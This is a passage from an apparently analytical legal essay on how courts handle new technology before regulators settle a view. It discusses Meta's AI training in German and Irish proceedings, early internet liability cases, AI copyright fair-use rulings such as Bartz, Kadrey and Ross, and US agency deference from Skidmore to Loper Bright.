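Pesch mainly criticizes the court for giving too much weight to a one-page press statement, issued the night before the hearing, that contained no legal reasoning and cited no provision of the GDPR. Her sources report that the judges said they would probably have to agree with the Irish authority. She also writes that the court relied on a Meta manager's written statements, which it called formal affirmations although they didn't meet the formal requirements. Freshfields sees the court's agreement with the authority as a strength, saying its reasoning was consistent with the competent authority's assessment and the EDPB's opinion.

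Ireland's Data Protection Commission never declared Meta's training lawful, though both sides make its statement sound more definite than it was. The Commission listed Meta's improvements, such as an easier objection form, and said that it would continue to assess compliance. Pesch's timeline describes the statement as allowing Meta to train lawfully if it took certain measures. Later in 2025 the Commission dealt with LinkedIn's AI training in much the same way, deciding only that it didn't need to intervene for the time being. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that it "has not approved or found compliant" that training.

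The Cologne judges accurately wrote that the Irish authority had not prohibited the training "so far" and meant to watch its effects, but they counted this as agreement with their own conclusion. They had learned the authority's legal view partly from the Hamburg official at the hearing. They also saw no reason to depart from safeguards that they said the EDPB had developed with this project in mind. But the EDPB's opinion contained general criteria, and Meta adopted its particular safeguards after recommendations from the Irish authority.

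Pesch is therefore right that the statement was poor evidence that the training was lawful. She is less convincing if she means that it decided the case. Most of the judgment's more than 30 pages are the court's own analysis, and the court cites the Irish position as support at the end of the balancing step. The statement doesn't mention sensitive data, and the court's argument on that subject doesn't rely on it.

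### The application that came too late

On 27 June 2025, a month after the training began, a Dutch foundation called SOMI also filed an urgent application, in a different German court. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) dismissed it on 12 August because the matter was no longer urgent. German appeals courts usually give applicants about one month to apply after learning of the planned conduct. SOMI had known of Meta's plan since April but applied 74 days after the announcement, while the consumer group in Cologne had applied after 28 days.

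SOMI replied that the extent of the training had become clear only at the Cologne hearing, but even then it waited another 36 days. Pesch objects that an ongoing breach differs from a future one, and that Meta kept changing its description of its plans. The court was willing to accept a longer wait for good reasons but found that SOMI had given none. The federal court in Minnesota took a similar view of xAI's three-month wait.

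The Schleswig judges remarked that the training very probably broke the ban on using sensitive data where posts concerned people who had no account, a point the Hamburg authority had also made at their hearing. They also saw a difference from search engines that the Cologne court had not addressed, namely that people can search for their own names but can't find out whether a training dataset contains them. These remarks did not affect the outcome because the court never reached the merits.

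If an applicant waits for the regulator's help before suing, the court may find that the matter can't have been urgent. An earlier application has to rely on thin evidence while the regulator is still undecided. The Irish authority expected Meta's report in October 2025, about six months after the announcement, and a group that waited until then would have lost any realistic chance of an urgent order. The safer course is therefore to apply within the month and ask the court to obtain the regulator's view.

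### What the authorities did next

Heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the Cologne judgment was final for the urgent proceedings, but that either side could still bring a full case. The head of the consumer group regretted that Meta was creating a fait accompli while considerable legal doubts remained. A later judgment could stop further training, but what the models had already learned would be hard to reverse.

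In April 2025, the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into X's use of posts to train Grok, which DIGIT linked to the previous year's court action. The authority announced two other inquiries that year, neither into Meta's AI training. Its dealings with Meta look more like what the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls supervision, a voluntary process in which the authority tries to influence a product before launch. The report distinguishes this from a formal inquiry, which can end in a finding and a fine.

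The Data Protection Commission can take a definite position without an inquiry. On 4 December 2026, its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) declared that training AI models on private communications is "not compliant with the GDPR". Several unnamed companies had planned to train models on messages that their AI agents could read, but promised not to. A court that receives an urgent application about private messages now has a clear answer from the lead authority, though without detailed reasons. The statement doesn't address whether training on public posts is lawful, so a court deciding that question would have to start from much the same material as the Cologne judges.

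### A circle of provisional views

The Hamburg authority dropped its planned action because of the Cologne ruling, as the lawyer Flemming Moos (2025) also concluded in *Update Datenschutz*. According to Pesch, the authority said it wanted a "consistent European stance". By then each institution was partly relying on another that had not reached a final view.

| Institution | What it had decided | What followed |
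|---|---|---|
| EDPB, December 2024 | General criteria for AI training | The Cologne court relied on safeguards that it traced to the Board |
| Irish authority, 21 May 2025 | No ban for the time being | The Cologne court saw its own conclusion as consistent with this |
| Cologne court, 23 May 2025 | No breach, after a summary review | Hamburg dropped its plan |
| Hamburg authority, 27 May 2025 | No urgent action | Meta began training with no order against it |

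Four institutions had looked at the training and let it go ahead, but none had made a final finding on it, and the later ones drew much of their confidence from the earlier ones. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be.

Hamburg's data protection authority had respectable reasons for stopping. It wasn't Meta's lead authority, so it could act only in exceptional circumstances, and a ban days after the judgment would have left Meta with contradictory answers from two German institutions. But the court had only refused one group's request on limited evidence, and its judgment didn't require an authority with its own powers and concerns to stop.

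To avoid starting such a circle, the judge facing the chain's launch should ask the regulator for a short written answer within five days on whether it has decided that the tool is lawful, decided not to investigate, or not yet decided. A regulator can usually say that much even if its guidance is months away. If it has not yet decided, she should not treat its answer as evidence for either side.

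She can then ask the chain for an undertaking like the one the Irish court obtained from X. The chain might, for example, agree to launch in ten stores instead of 400. If it refuses, its reasons will help her estimate what a short delay would cost. If a document that could settle the dispute is due within weeks, she should delay the launch until it is issued, provided her procedural rules allow this and the chain's losses would be modest.

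If she refuses the application, she should write that she reviewed the law summarily, that the regulator hasn't reached a view, and that she has not ruled that the tool is lawful. She should also set a date for the full hearing and let the disability group return sooner if the regulator changes its position. The equality body, which may be preparing its own order, would then know that her ruling gives it no reason to stop.

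## Ruling narrowly: early internet cases and AI copyright

Suppose the judge's 180-day pause ends and the regulator still hasn't published its final guidance. She has to decide whether a recruiter who looked at a score for ten seconds, without opening the recording, really reviewed the application. She may misjudge how recruiters work, but she can word her ruling so that a mistake does little harm outside this case.

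### How to word a narrow ruling

A judge should start with the facts the parties proved and describe them in enough detail for another court to compare them with its own case. But Yu and Hutson found that about 40% of the federal opinions they analyzed, excluding those about AI in legal proceedings, described a system as AI without explaining what kind. A later court can't tell from such an opinion whether the system in its case works the same way.

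A flexible standard usually handles changes in technology better than a fixed rule. If a judge held that a recruiter must spend two minutes on each recording, the rule would make no sense for a tool that produces written summaries. She could instead require the recruiter to have enough information, time and authority to reach a different result from the tool's. Employers will find that harder to apply, as is usual with flexible standards.

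She can also say which facts would have changed the result, and leave open any question that she doesn't need to answer. The core of her ruling might read:

> The recruiter saw a score and a rank for about ten seconds and had no other information about the applicant. That was not human review. The result might have been different if the recruiter had first read the transcript. The court does not decide how long a review must last or whether it must include the recording.

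Disputes from the early internet are a good test of this approach because three decades have passed and the consequences are visible.

### How moderation came to increase liability

CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville, which an outside company wrote and uploaded. The owners of a competing newsletter sued CompuServe because Rumorville called their venture a scam. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), Peter Leisure, a federal judge in New York, compared the service to a library or newsstand. Such a distributor is liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know of it, and CompuServe had no chance to read Rumorville before subscribers did.

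Prodigy, a rival service with about two million subscribers, advertised itself as suitable for families. It had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who enforced the guidelines. In October 1994, an anonymous user wrote on its Money Talk board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. (The brokerage's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.) Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for $200 million.

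In May 1995 Stuart Ain, a state trial judge on Long Island, held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control what its users wrote, and so could be liable for the post even if it hadn't known about it. Together, the two rulings meant a service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

Ain's ruling was narrow in most respects. He decided one preliminary issue between two parties, relied on facts about Prodigy's practices, and said he agreed with *Cubby*. He even made clear what would change the result, but unfortunately it was less moderation, which few people wanted. A judge who names the decisive facts also tells companies which facts to change, so she should ask how they will respond. If the judge in the hiring dispute stressed the ten seconds, a vendor could add a timer that kept each score on screen for two minutes. If she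 instead stressed that the recruiter had nothing but the score, employers would have to provide more information.

### Section 230 and *Zeran v. AOL*

Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, responded to the Prodigy ruling within weeks. Their proposal became Section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996, less than nine months after Ain ruled. Its two main protections are that no one may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided, and that a service isn't liable for removing objectionable material in good faith.

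Section 230 clearly protected Prodigy from liability as a publisher. But it doesn't mention distributors, so it left open to argument whether it also protected a service that knew about a libel and did nothing. Such a service would have been liable under *Cubby*.

Kenneth Zeran's case raised that question. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with it. AOL removed the post after he reported it, but more appeared, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts and for refusing to publish a retraction.

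In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), the federal appeals court in Virginia held that a distributor is one type of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran had warned it. Chief Judge Wilkinson reasoned that liability after a warning would give a service a strong motive to delete anything that anyone complained about. It could also discourage a service from looking for harmful posts, since it would be liable for those it knew about.

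Other courts adopted this reading, and it has mostly held for 29 years. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that it went further than the text of Section 230. The Supreme Court had a chance to interpret the statute in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without doing so.

This history contains two separate problems, though people sometimes tell it as a single warning against ruling on new technology too early. The Prodigy ruling was probably premature. Ain had little evidence of how services would react, and he noted himself that a bill pending in Congress might override his decision. But the damage was brief because one trial judge's ruling bound nobody else and legislators were already revising telecoms law. That was partly luck, since most judges can't count on Congress to correct them within a year.

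*Zeran* shows how long a broad reading of a statute can last. The court interpreted a new law for an industry that had barely begun, and courts later applied that reading to social networks and dating apps, which nobody in the case had described. Companies built their businesses on it and had strong reason to defend it. Congress has made only one major exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018.

The court could have ruled more narrowly by holding that Section 230 left some liability for services that ignored a clear warning, and sending the case back to establish whether AOL had acted reasonably. It is hard to know whether that would have been better. In 2000, EU legislators chose to allow liability after a warning, and large platforms still operate in Europe, so Wilkinson's fears may have been exaggerated. But many American companies had already grown under *Zeran* before they faced the European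 rule.

### Lessig's argument for small decisions

In *The Path of Cyberlaw* (1995), the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that judges didn't yet know enough to settle constitutional rights online. Judges usually apply old principles to new facts by analogy, but in 1995 they couldn't tell which analogy to use, because an online bulletin board was like a newspaper in some respects and a telephone or a street corner in others. Most people also had no settled expectations about privacy or anonymity online, and judges had hardly used the technology, so their own expectations were a poor guide.

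He therefore wanted lower courts to decide individual disputes and disagree with one another before the Supreme Court settled the question. He thought that if the Court had to say immediately what free speech meant in cyberspace, it would get the answer "fundamentally wrong".

Lessig's article argues that courts should make many small rulings and learn from them, so it doesn't support waiting, though the retail chain could quote it that way. His later book, *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), also weakens the case for waiting because it argues that software design controls what people can do much as law does. If courts hold back, engineers and their employers decide what people can do.

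### Caution in *Denver Area*, firmness in *Reno*

The Supreme Court soon faced the problem Lessig had described in *Denver Area v. FCC* (1996), a case about a law on indecent cable television programs. In the main opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer refused to choose between treating cable like broadcasting, a telephone company or a bookstore. Justice David Souter agreed and quoted Lessig. He wrote that because the technology was changing so quickly, judges should be "shy about saying the final word today" on what would be reasonable tomorrow. He suggested that they borrow the doctors' rule, "First, do no harm."

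The ruling was hard to apply. The justices wrote six opinions, upheld one provision and struck down two. Justice Anthony Kennedy called the reasoning for upholding the one provision "adrift" because it gave lower courts no standard to follow.

A year later, in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court struck down provisions that made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online or display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. (Section 230 came from the same act and survived.) Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that the internet deserved full free speech protection. Broadcasters receive less protection, partly because frequencies are scarce, whereas anyone with a connection could publish online. Souter joined this firm ruling without writing separately.

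*Reno* has a good reputation for several reasons. The trial court had made hundreds of findings about how the internet worked, most of which the two sides had agreed on. Stevens applied an existing standard instead of inventing one for a new medium. He also explained the law's specific flaws, such as its vague terms and its lack of an exception for parental consent, so Congress could try again with a narrower law. His central observation, that the internet lets ordinary people speak to huge audiences, became more accurate over the next decade.

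In *Reno*, the Court relied partly on evidence that websites had no affordable way to check visitors' ages. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to verify visitors' ages. The majority distinguished *Reno* as a case about a much broader ban and pointed out how much the internet had changed. Stevens had tied his reasoning about age checks to the technology of the time, so the later Court could depart from it without overruling *Reno*.

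The comparison only modestly supports a general preference for caution. Two decisions can't show which approach works better, and people may admire *Reno* partly because they like the result. But the comparison suggests that a court can safely rule firmly when the facts are thoroughly proved and a familiar standard fits them.

### Assuming the hard question away

In *Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department gave officers pagers, and the service provider charged it extra when an officer's messages went over a limit. Sergeant Jeff Quon repeatedly exceeded it. The police chief ordered a review of the transcripts to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. Many of Quon's messages were personal, and some of those were sexual. Quon claimed that the review was an unlawful search.

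In *City of Ontario v. Quon*, Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Supreme Court, assumed that Quon had a right to privacy in messages on his employer's device and held that the search of those messages was reasonable anyway. The Court therefore did not decide when employees have such a right. Kennedy warned that courts risk error if they rule too fully on new technology before its role in society is clear. Justice Antonin Scalia thought this was an excuse for avoiding the Court's duty, and predicted that lower courts would look through the opinion for hints about the question it left open.

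Quon would have lost however the Court answered the question it avoided. The judge in the hiring dispute can also leave the legal question open if one side would lose either way. For example, she might assume that the law requires a recruiter to consider something beyond the score, and find that this recruiter did. But on these facts, whether the chain wins depends on what counts as review, so she can't avoid the question by assuming an answer.

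*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows that a court can rule on narrow grounds even when the consequences are large. The law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to about 170 million American users. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January and ruled on 17 January, two days before the law took effect. It assumed that the free speech guarantee applied, upheld the law because of the data TikTok collected, and didn't decide whether fear of covert propaganda would have been reason enough. The Court repeated an older warning that courts should take care not to "embarrass the future", and expressly confined its ruling to TikTok's situation. That limited the ruling's effect on other platforms, but TikTok still lost completely, and the narrow reasoning didn't help the app's users.

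### The Copyright Office's unfinished report

American judges have faced much the same choice over whether companies may train AI on copyrighted books without permission. The answer usually depends on fair use, which courts decide by considering four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is "transformative" if it gives the material a new purpose or character, which favors a finding of fair use.

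On 9 May 2025, the US Copyright Office released a "pre-publication" version of *Generative AI Training*, the third part of its study of copyright and AI. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some wouldn't. It thought noncommercial research that doesn't reproduce the works would probably be fair, but that copying from pirate sites to generate competing content probably wouldn't be if the company could have bought a license.

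The Office said it expected no substantive changes in the final version. But the Trump administration dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day, which made it harder to predict whether her successor would stand by the conclusions. Courts had no clear date by which to expect the Office's settled view.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled the next month, two days apart.

### How the two judges limited their rulings

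*Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned the books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. Anthropic wanted the court to treat all of this as one use, training. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup separated the uses and considered each one on its own:

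- Training the models was fair use, and "spectacularly" transformative.
- Scanning the printed books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each copy, destroyed it, and kept one digital replacement.
- Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use.
- He didn't decide about other copies that engineers had made from the library, because the evidence was too thin.

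Alsup also limited what the training ruling covered. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and he wrote that they would have "a different case" if it did. He doubted that a company could ever justify downloading pirated books that it could have bought. But he said he "need not decide this case on that rule" because Anthropic had kept the books even after deciding not to train on them.

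Limits like these can help a later court, as Alsup's order shows. A few months earlier, Judge Stephanos Bibas in Delaware had rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about an AI legal search engine, but had emphasized twice that the system was not generative AI. Alsup could therefore reach the opposite result on training without declaring Bibas wrong.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he warned against concluding that the training was lawful. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge* quotes him as saying that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and failed to develop a record to support the right one. Because the case wasn't a class action, other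 authors remained free to sue.

The judge thought the right argument was "market dilution", the claim that AI can produce so many competing books that people buy fewer human-written ones. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) reports that he wrote that the plaintiffs might very well have won with evidence of it. Naming the decisive facts in this way helps the next plaintiff.

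But Chhabria also said that training on copyrighted works would probably be illegal in most cases because of dilution, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). He had just found that the plaintiffs provided too little evidence of dilution in this case, so his prediction about most other cases rested on very little. He also didn't need it to rule for Meta. Lawyers call such remarks dicta, and other courts don't have to follow them.

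### The disagreement over market harm

Alsup rejected the dilution argument entirely. He assumed that AI would lead to many more competing works, but compared the authors' complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same effect. In his view, copyright law encourages original works and doesn't protect authors from competition.

Mass Law Blog reports that Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because a language model lets a single user mass-produce commercial text. The U.S. Copyright Office notes in its summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, that he expected the harm to vary with the type of work. Readers might accept an AI-written romance novel as a substitute for a human one but still want a particular historian's book.

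| Issue | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* | Copyright Office report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated sources | Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was infringement | Relevant, but made no difference here | Count against fair use, but don't decide it alone |
| Lost license fees for training | Don't count | Don't count | Count where licensing is available or feasible |
| Competition from non-infringing AI works | Doesn't count | Can count heavily, with evidence | Can count |

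Alsup's reasoning about competing books is much broader than the rest of his order. He assumed the worst about them and still ruled for Anthropic, so mistakes about those facts would not undermine his conclusion. But he also implied that no amount of evidence about competing books could help a future author. Chhabria's holding depends on the plaintiffs' lack of evidence, so a better-prepared plaintiff can avoid it.

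The statute's wording slightly favors Chhabria, since "the effect of the use upon the potential market" is a broad phrase. But his theory is hard to apply in practice, because an author would have to show that copying books like hers caused the flood of competing works. If Meta could have built an almost equally good model from licensed and public-domain books, many of those works would have appeared anyway.

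A regulator could help answer that factual question by studying sales of different kinds of books, but only an appeals court or Congress can settle whether this sort of harm counts under the statute.

### What use the judges made of the report

Alsup ruled six weeks after the Office released its report, and held a hearing in between, but he didn't mention the report in his order. He also relied on a comparison between AI training and human learning that the Office had rejected.

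Chhabria's theory closely resembles the Office's, but he doesn't seem to have needed the Office to suggest it. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) recounts that he repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market. The hearing was on 1 May, eight days before the Office's report appeared. The Office's summary of *Kadrey* doesn't mention that he relied on the report. Both judges disagreed with the Office about lost license fees.

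Waiting for the final report probably would not have changed either ruling. The Office had already published its full reasoning, and the judges disagreed mainly about what the law meant. The final version would have contained the same arguments, with a firmer status.

### The settlement and the first appeal

No higher court will review Alsup's training ruling in *Bartz*, because the parties settled in August 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the deal covers only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. Alsup's decision to treat the library separately therefore mattered more to the company's finances than his view of training did. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that Chhabria rejected the argument that the books' pirated origin defeated fair use.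 A third company that had done the same couldn't have known which result to expect.

An appeals court first ruled on AI training and fair use on 29 September 2026, in the *Ross* case. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. Ross Intelligence used thousands of these headnotes to train a competing search engine. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026) describes how the trial judge, Bibas, ruled in 2023 and then reversed himself on nearly every issue in 2025. In 2023 he had left most of the fair use question to a jury, so he could correct himself before anyone had acted on a final answer.

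The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed with his second view. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross had argued that training was a new use because customers never saw the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves treated training as an intermediate step toward a product that did much the same job as Westlaw and called it "minimally transformative at best".

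Before the argument, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed how the case differed from the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system didn't generate text, the headnotes were less creative than novels, and the two companies competed directly. The court apparently wanted to keep the cases distinct. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case. It also reports that copyright lawyers expected parties in pending cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

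Advocates were already doing so. Within ten days, the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued from the other side that the decision had done "a disservice to fair use". A novelist could now argue that training is also an intermediate step toward a chatbot that writes novels. An AI company could reply that its chatbot does many other things, while Ross's product did one. Both arguments are consistent with what the court wrote. A court has much less control over how others use its reasons than over what it decides.

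### The cost of leaving questions open

Narrow rulings give less guidance to people outside the case. *Ross* began in 2020, and the company closed its service in 2021. After more than six years of litigation, the appeals ruling expressly doesn't address the technology at issue in most other AI copyright lawsuits, so the parties in those lawsuits must still argue about fair use.

Yu and Hutson call the wider pattern "piecemeal" governance. Mass Law Blog suggests that a statute, perhaps with collective or compulsory licenses, might address a threat as general as market dilution better than case-by-case rulings. That is sensible if a legislature will act, but the judge in a pending case can't assume it will.

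Lessig's method depends on someone eventually drawing lessons from the small cases, but a judge cannot assume that the Supreme Court will do so soon. Wilf-Townsend expects the Court to avoid AI copyright cases as long as possible, unless a lower court endangers the industry's finances or appeals courts disagree about something important. Lower courts make such a disagreement harder to see when they present their rulings as narrow.

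The invented figures for the hiring dispute give a rough idea of the trade-off. With a 35% chance of error, the expected cost of a mistake is $21 million for a broad ruling and $7 million for a narrow one. If the questions a narrow ruling leaves open lead to lawsuits that a broad ruling would have prevented, at $2 million each, seven lawsuits would cancel out the $14 million saving. Seven is a small number when thousands of employers use similar tools.

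She can reduce that drawback without deciding more than she needs to. She could explain that human review is meant to let a person catch the tool's mistakes, so that other employers can apply the reasoning to their own systems. She could also publish a summary of the access logs and send the judgment to the regulator, whose final guidance could address the questions she left open. If the recruiters' testimony, the experts and the public comments all show that nobody can judge an applicant from a score alone, she can say so for every tool of this kind, but she would still have no reason to set a minimum number of seconds for each review.

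## The weight of guidance before and after a judgment

The judge has ruled that a recruiter who spent ten seconds looking at only a score and a rank did not review the application. If the regulator takes the opposite view in its final guidance a month later, the three applicants keep their win unless an appeals court reverses it. The order about the chain's future hiring is less secure because a court can change such an order when the law changes, though new guidance alone will rarely justify a change. Other employers need to know whether the next court will follow her ruling or the guidance. In the United States, that depends on how much weight a court must give an agency's reading of a statute, and the Supreme Court has changed its answer twice since 1944.

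### From *Skidmore* to *Loper Bright*

In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), seven workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights they had spent on the premises in case of fire. Alarms were rare, and the men mostly slept or amused themselves. The federal official who administered the wage law told the Supreme Court that he would count those hours as work, except for time spent eating and sleeping. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that such an opinion doesn't bind courts, but that judges may use it for guidance. Its weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, how consistent its position has been, and whatever else gives the opinion "power to persuade".

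*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies' interpretations much more weight. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat a whole factory as one "source" of air pollution, so a company could install a new polluting machine if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The Supreme Court found that Congress hadn't settled what "source" meant, so it asked only whether the agency's interpretation was reasonable.

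Guidance rarely benefited from this deference. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), the Court reserved *Chevron* mainly for agency decisions that carry the force of law, so courts assessed opinion letters and similar documents under *Skidmore*. Congress never gave the EEOC the power to write binding rules on what counts as discrimination under Title VII, so courts had treated its Title VII guidelines as merely persuasive since the 1970s. The end of *Chevron* therefore changed little for hiring cases under Title VII.

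That end came in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision Holding That Text Messages* (2026) quotes the ruling's central instruction that judges must "exercise their independent judgment" about whether an agency has acted within its authority. Under *Skidmore*, they can still consult the agency's view, which is most useful if the agency formed it around the time the statute passed and has kept it since. Guidance on AI seldom dates from that time, because most of the statutes it interprets are decades older than the technology.

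*Loper Bright* also recognized that Congress can expressly delegate power to an agency, for example to define a term or to set limits that are "reasonable" or "appropriate". The court then checks that the agency stayed within its power and reasoned sensibly, but doesn't choose the definition itself. If the statute in the hiring dispute required "human review as defined by the regulator", the judge would have much less freedom than she has under one that simply requires human review. A chain that relies on such a power should have to show her the clause that grants it. *Loper Bright* concerns federal courts reading federal statutes, and the states have their own rules on deference to state agencies.

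### The order of answers in the broadband dispute

While *Chevron* was in force, an agency could sometimes override an earlier court ruling. The clearest example is a long dispute over internet access.

In the late 1990s, AT&T was buying a company whose cable network served Portland, Oregon. The city approved the transfer on condition that AT&T let competing internet providers use its cable lines. AT&T refused and sued. The case depended on how the Communications Act classified broadband. A company that offers a "telecommunications service", such as an ordinary phone line, is a common carrier and has to serve everyone on fair terms, while one that offers an "information service", such as email, is exempt from most of those duties. The FCC had not said which category cable broadband belonged to, and it avoided the question even in its brief in the case.

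In *AT&T v. City of Portland* (2000), the Ninth Circuit decided how to classify cable internet service without a ruling from the FCC. It held that sending data over cable lines was a telecommunications service, which a city can't regulate through a cable franchise. AT&T won, but the court's reasoning could have made the whole cable industry common carriers.

The FCC disagreed two years later and classified cable broadband as an information service only. Brand X, a small internet provider, challenged this, and the Ninth Circuit followed its *Portland* ruling and rejected the FCC's view. In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a court's earlier reading of a statute binds an agency only if the court found the statute unambiguous. In *Portland* the Ninth Circuit had only chosen the best reading,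 so the FCC could choose another reasonable one. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that executive officials could now reverse judges, and Thomas disowned the decision in 2020.

The FCC then reversed its position three times, each time after the presidency had changed parties. By then the dispute was about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers shouldn't block, slow or favor particular websites. The FCC could impose its strongest rules only if it classified internet service as telecommunications.

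| Date | Who decided | Classification of broadband |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Ninth Circuit (*Portland*) | Cable broadband includes a telecommunications service |
| March 2002 | FCC | Information service |
| June 2005 | Supreme Court (*Brand X*) | The FCC's reading is reasonable and prevails |
| 2015 | FCC | Telecommunications service; a federal appeals court upholds this in 2016 |
| 2017 | FCC | Information service; the same court upholds this in 2019 |
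| April 2024 | FCC | Telecommunications service |
| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Information service, whatever the FCC thinks |

When the Sixth Circuit ruled, six months after *Loper Bright*, it no longer had to ask whether the FCC's reading was reasonable. It looked for the best reading instead, and remarked that it could now end the agency's "vacillations". *Brand X* didn't bind the court, because the Supreme Court had found the FCC's 2002 reading permissible without deciding whether it was right. The Sixth Circuit's reading contradicts the one the Ninth Circuit had thought best almost 25 years earlier.

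### Whether a regulator can still correct an early ruling

*Brand X* depended on *Chevron*. If an agency's reasonable reading no longer prevails over a court's, the agency can't use that reading to displace a court's earlier decision. A ruling like *Portland* would now bind trial courts and later appeals panels in the Ninth Circuit until the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changed it. The regulator could still argue that the first court was wrong, but it would have to overcome that precedent.

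An early appeals court ruling is therefore harder for a regulator to correct than it was before 2024, which gives the chain a better argument for waiting than it had under *Chevron*. Guidance can persuade judges while the question is open, but it loses most of that influence once an appeals court has decided it.

The argument is much weaker in the hiring dispute, where a trial judge's ruling binds no other court. Even after an appeals court has ruled, the regulator can try to persuade courts in other parts of the country. It may also have other powers. For example, Congress lets the FCC decline to enforce some telecommunications duties, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Portland*. The FCC could have spared cable companies from most common-carrier rules without disputing the court's reading.

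The regulator's answer may also be wrong. The relevant definitions in the Communications Act have stayed the same since 1996, so the FCC's alternating answers can't all have been the best reading of them. A court that began waiting in 2000 would have received one answer in 2002 and the opposite answer in 2015.

The end of *Chevron* also makes guidance less likely to change the outcome, at least where it would have received full deference. Suppose an appeals court's mistake about human review costs employers and applicants $20 million a year. If the regulator can override the court after three years, the mistake costs $60 million. If only Congress can correct it, and takes six years, it costs $120 million. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance the guidance arrives, and that it would reduce the risk of error by 20 percentage points. Waiting then saves $9.6 million in the three-year case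 and $19.2 million in the six-year case. But if a court that is free to reject the guidance learns only half as much from it, the reduction is 10 points and the saving in the six-year case falls to $9.6 million. These figures are invented, and the two effects won't usually cancel out exactly, but the example shows why longer-lasting mistakes don't by themselves justify a longer pause.

### Faxes and the freedom of trial courts

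*Loper Bright* left FCC orders with one special protection, the Hobbs Act. Only federal appeals courts may determine the validity of most of these orders, and challengers must file within 60 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains. Many courts had concluded that trial judges must accept whatever the FCC said about the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 law against unwanted calls and faxes. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025) lists seven federal appeals courts that had taken this view.

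The Supreme Court rejected it in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). A chiropractic practice had sued McKesson, a health care company, over unsolicited fax advertisements. During the lawsuit, the FCC announced that the TCPA didn't cover faxes received through an online service. According to Weil's *Supreme Court Holds That the Hobbs Act Does Not Bar District Courts* (2025), the trial judge thought he had to accept this interpretation. He ruled for McKesson, although no judge had considered whether the FCC was correct.

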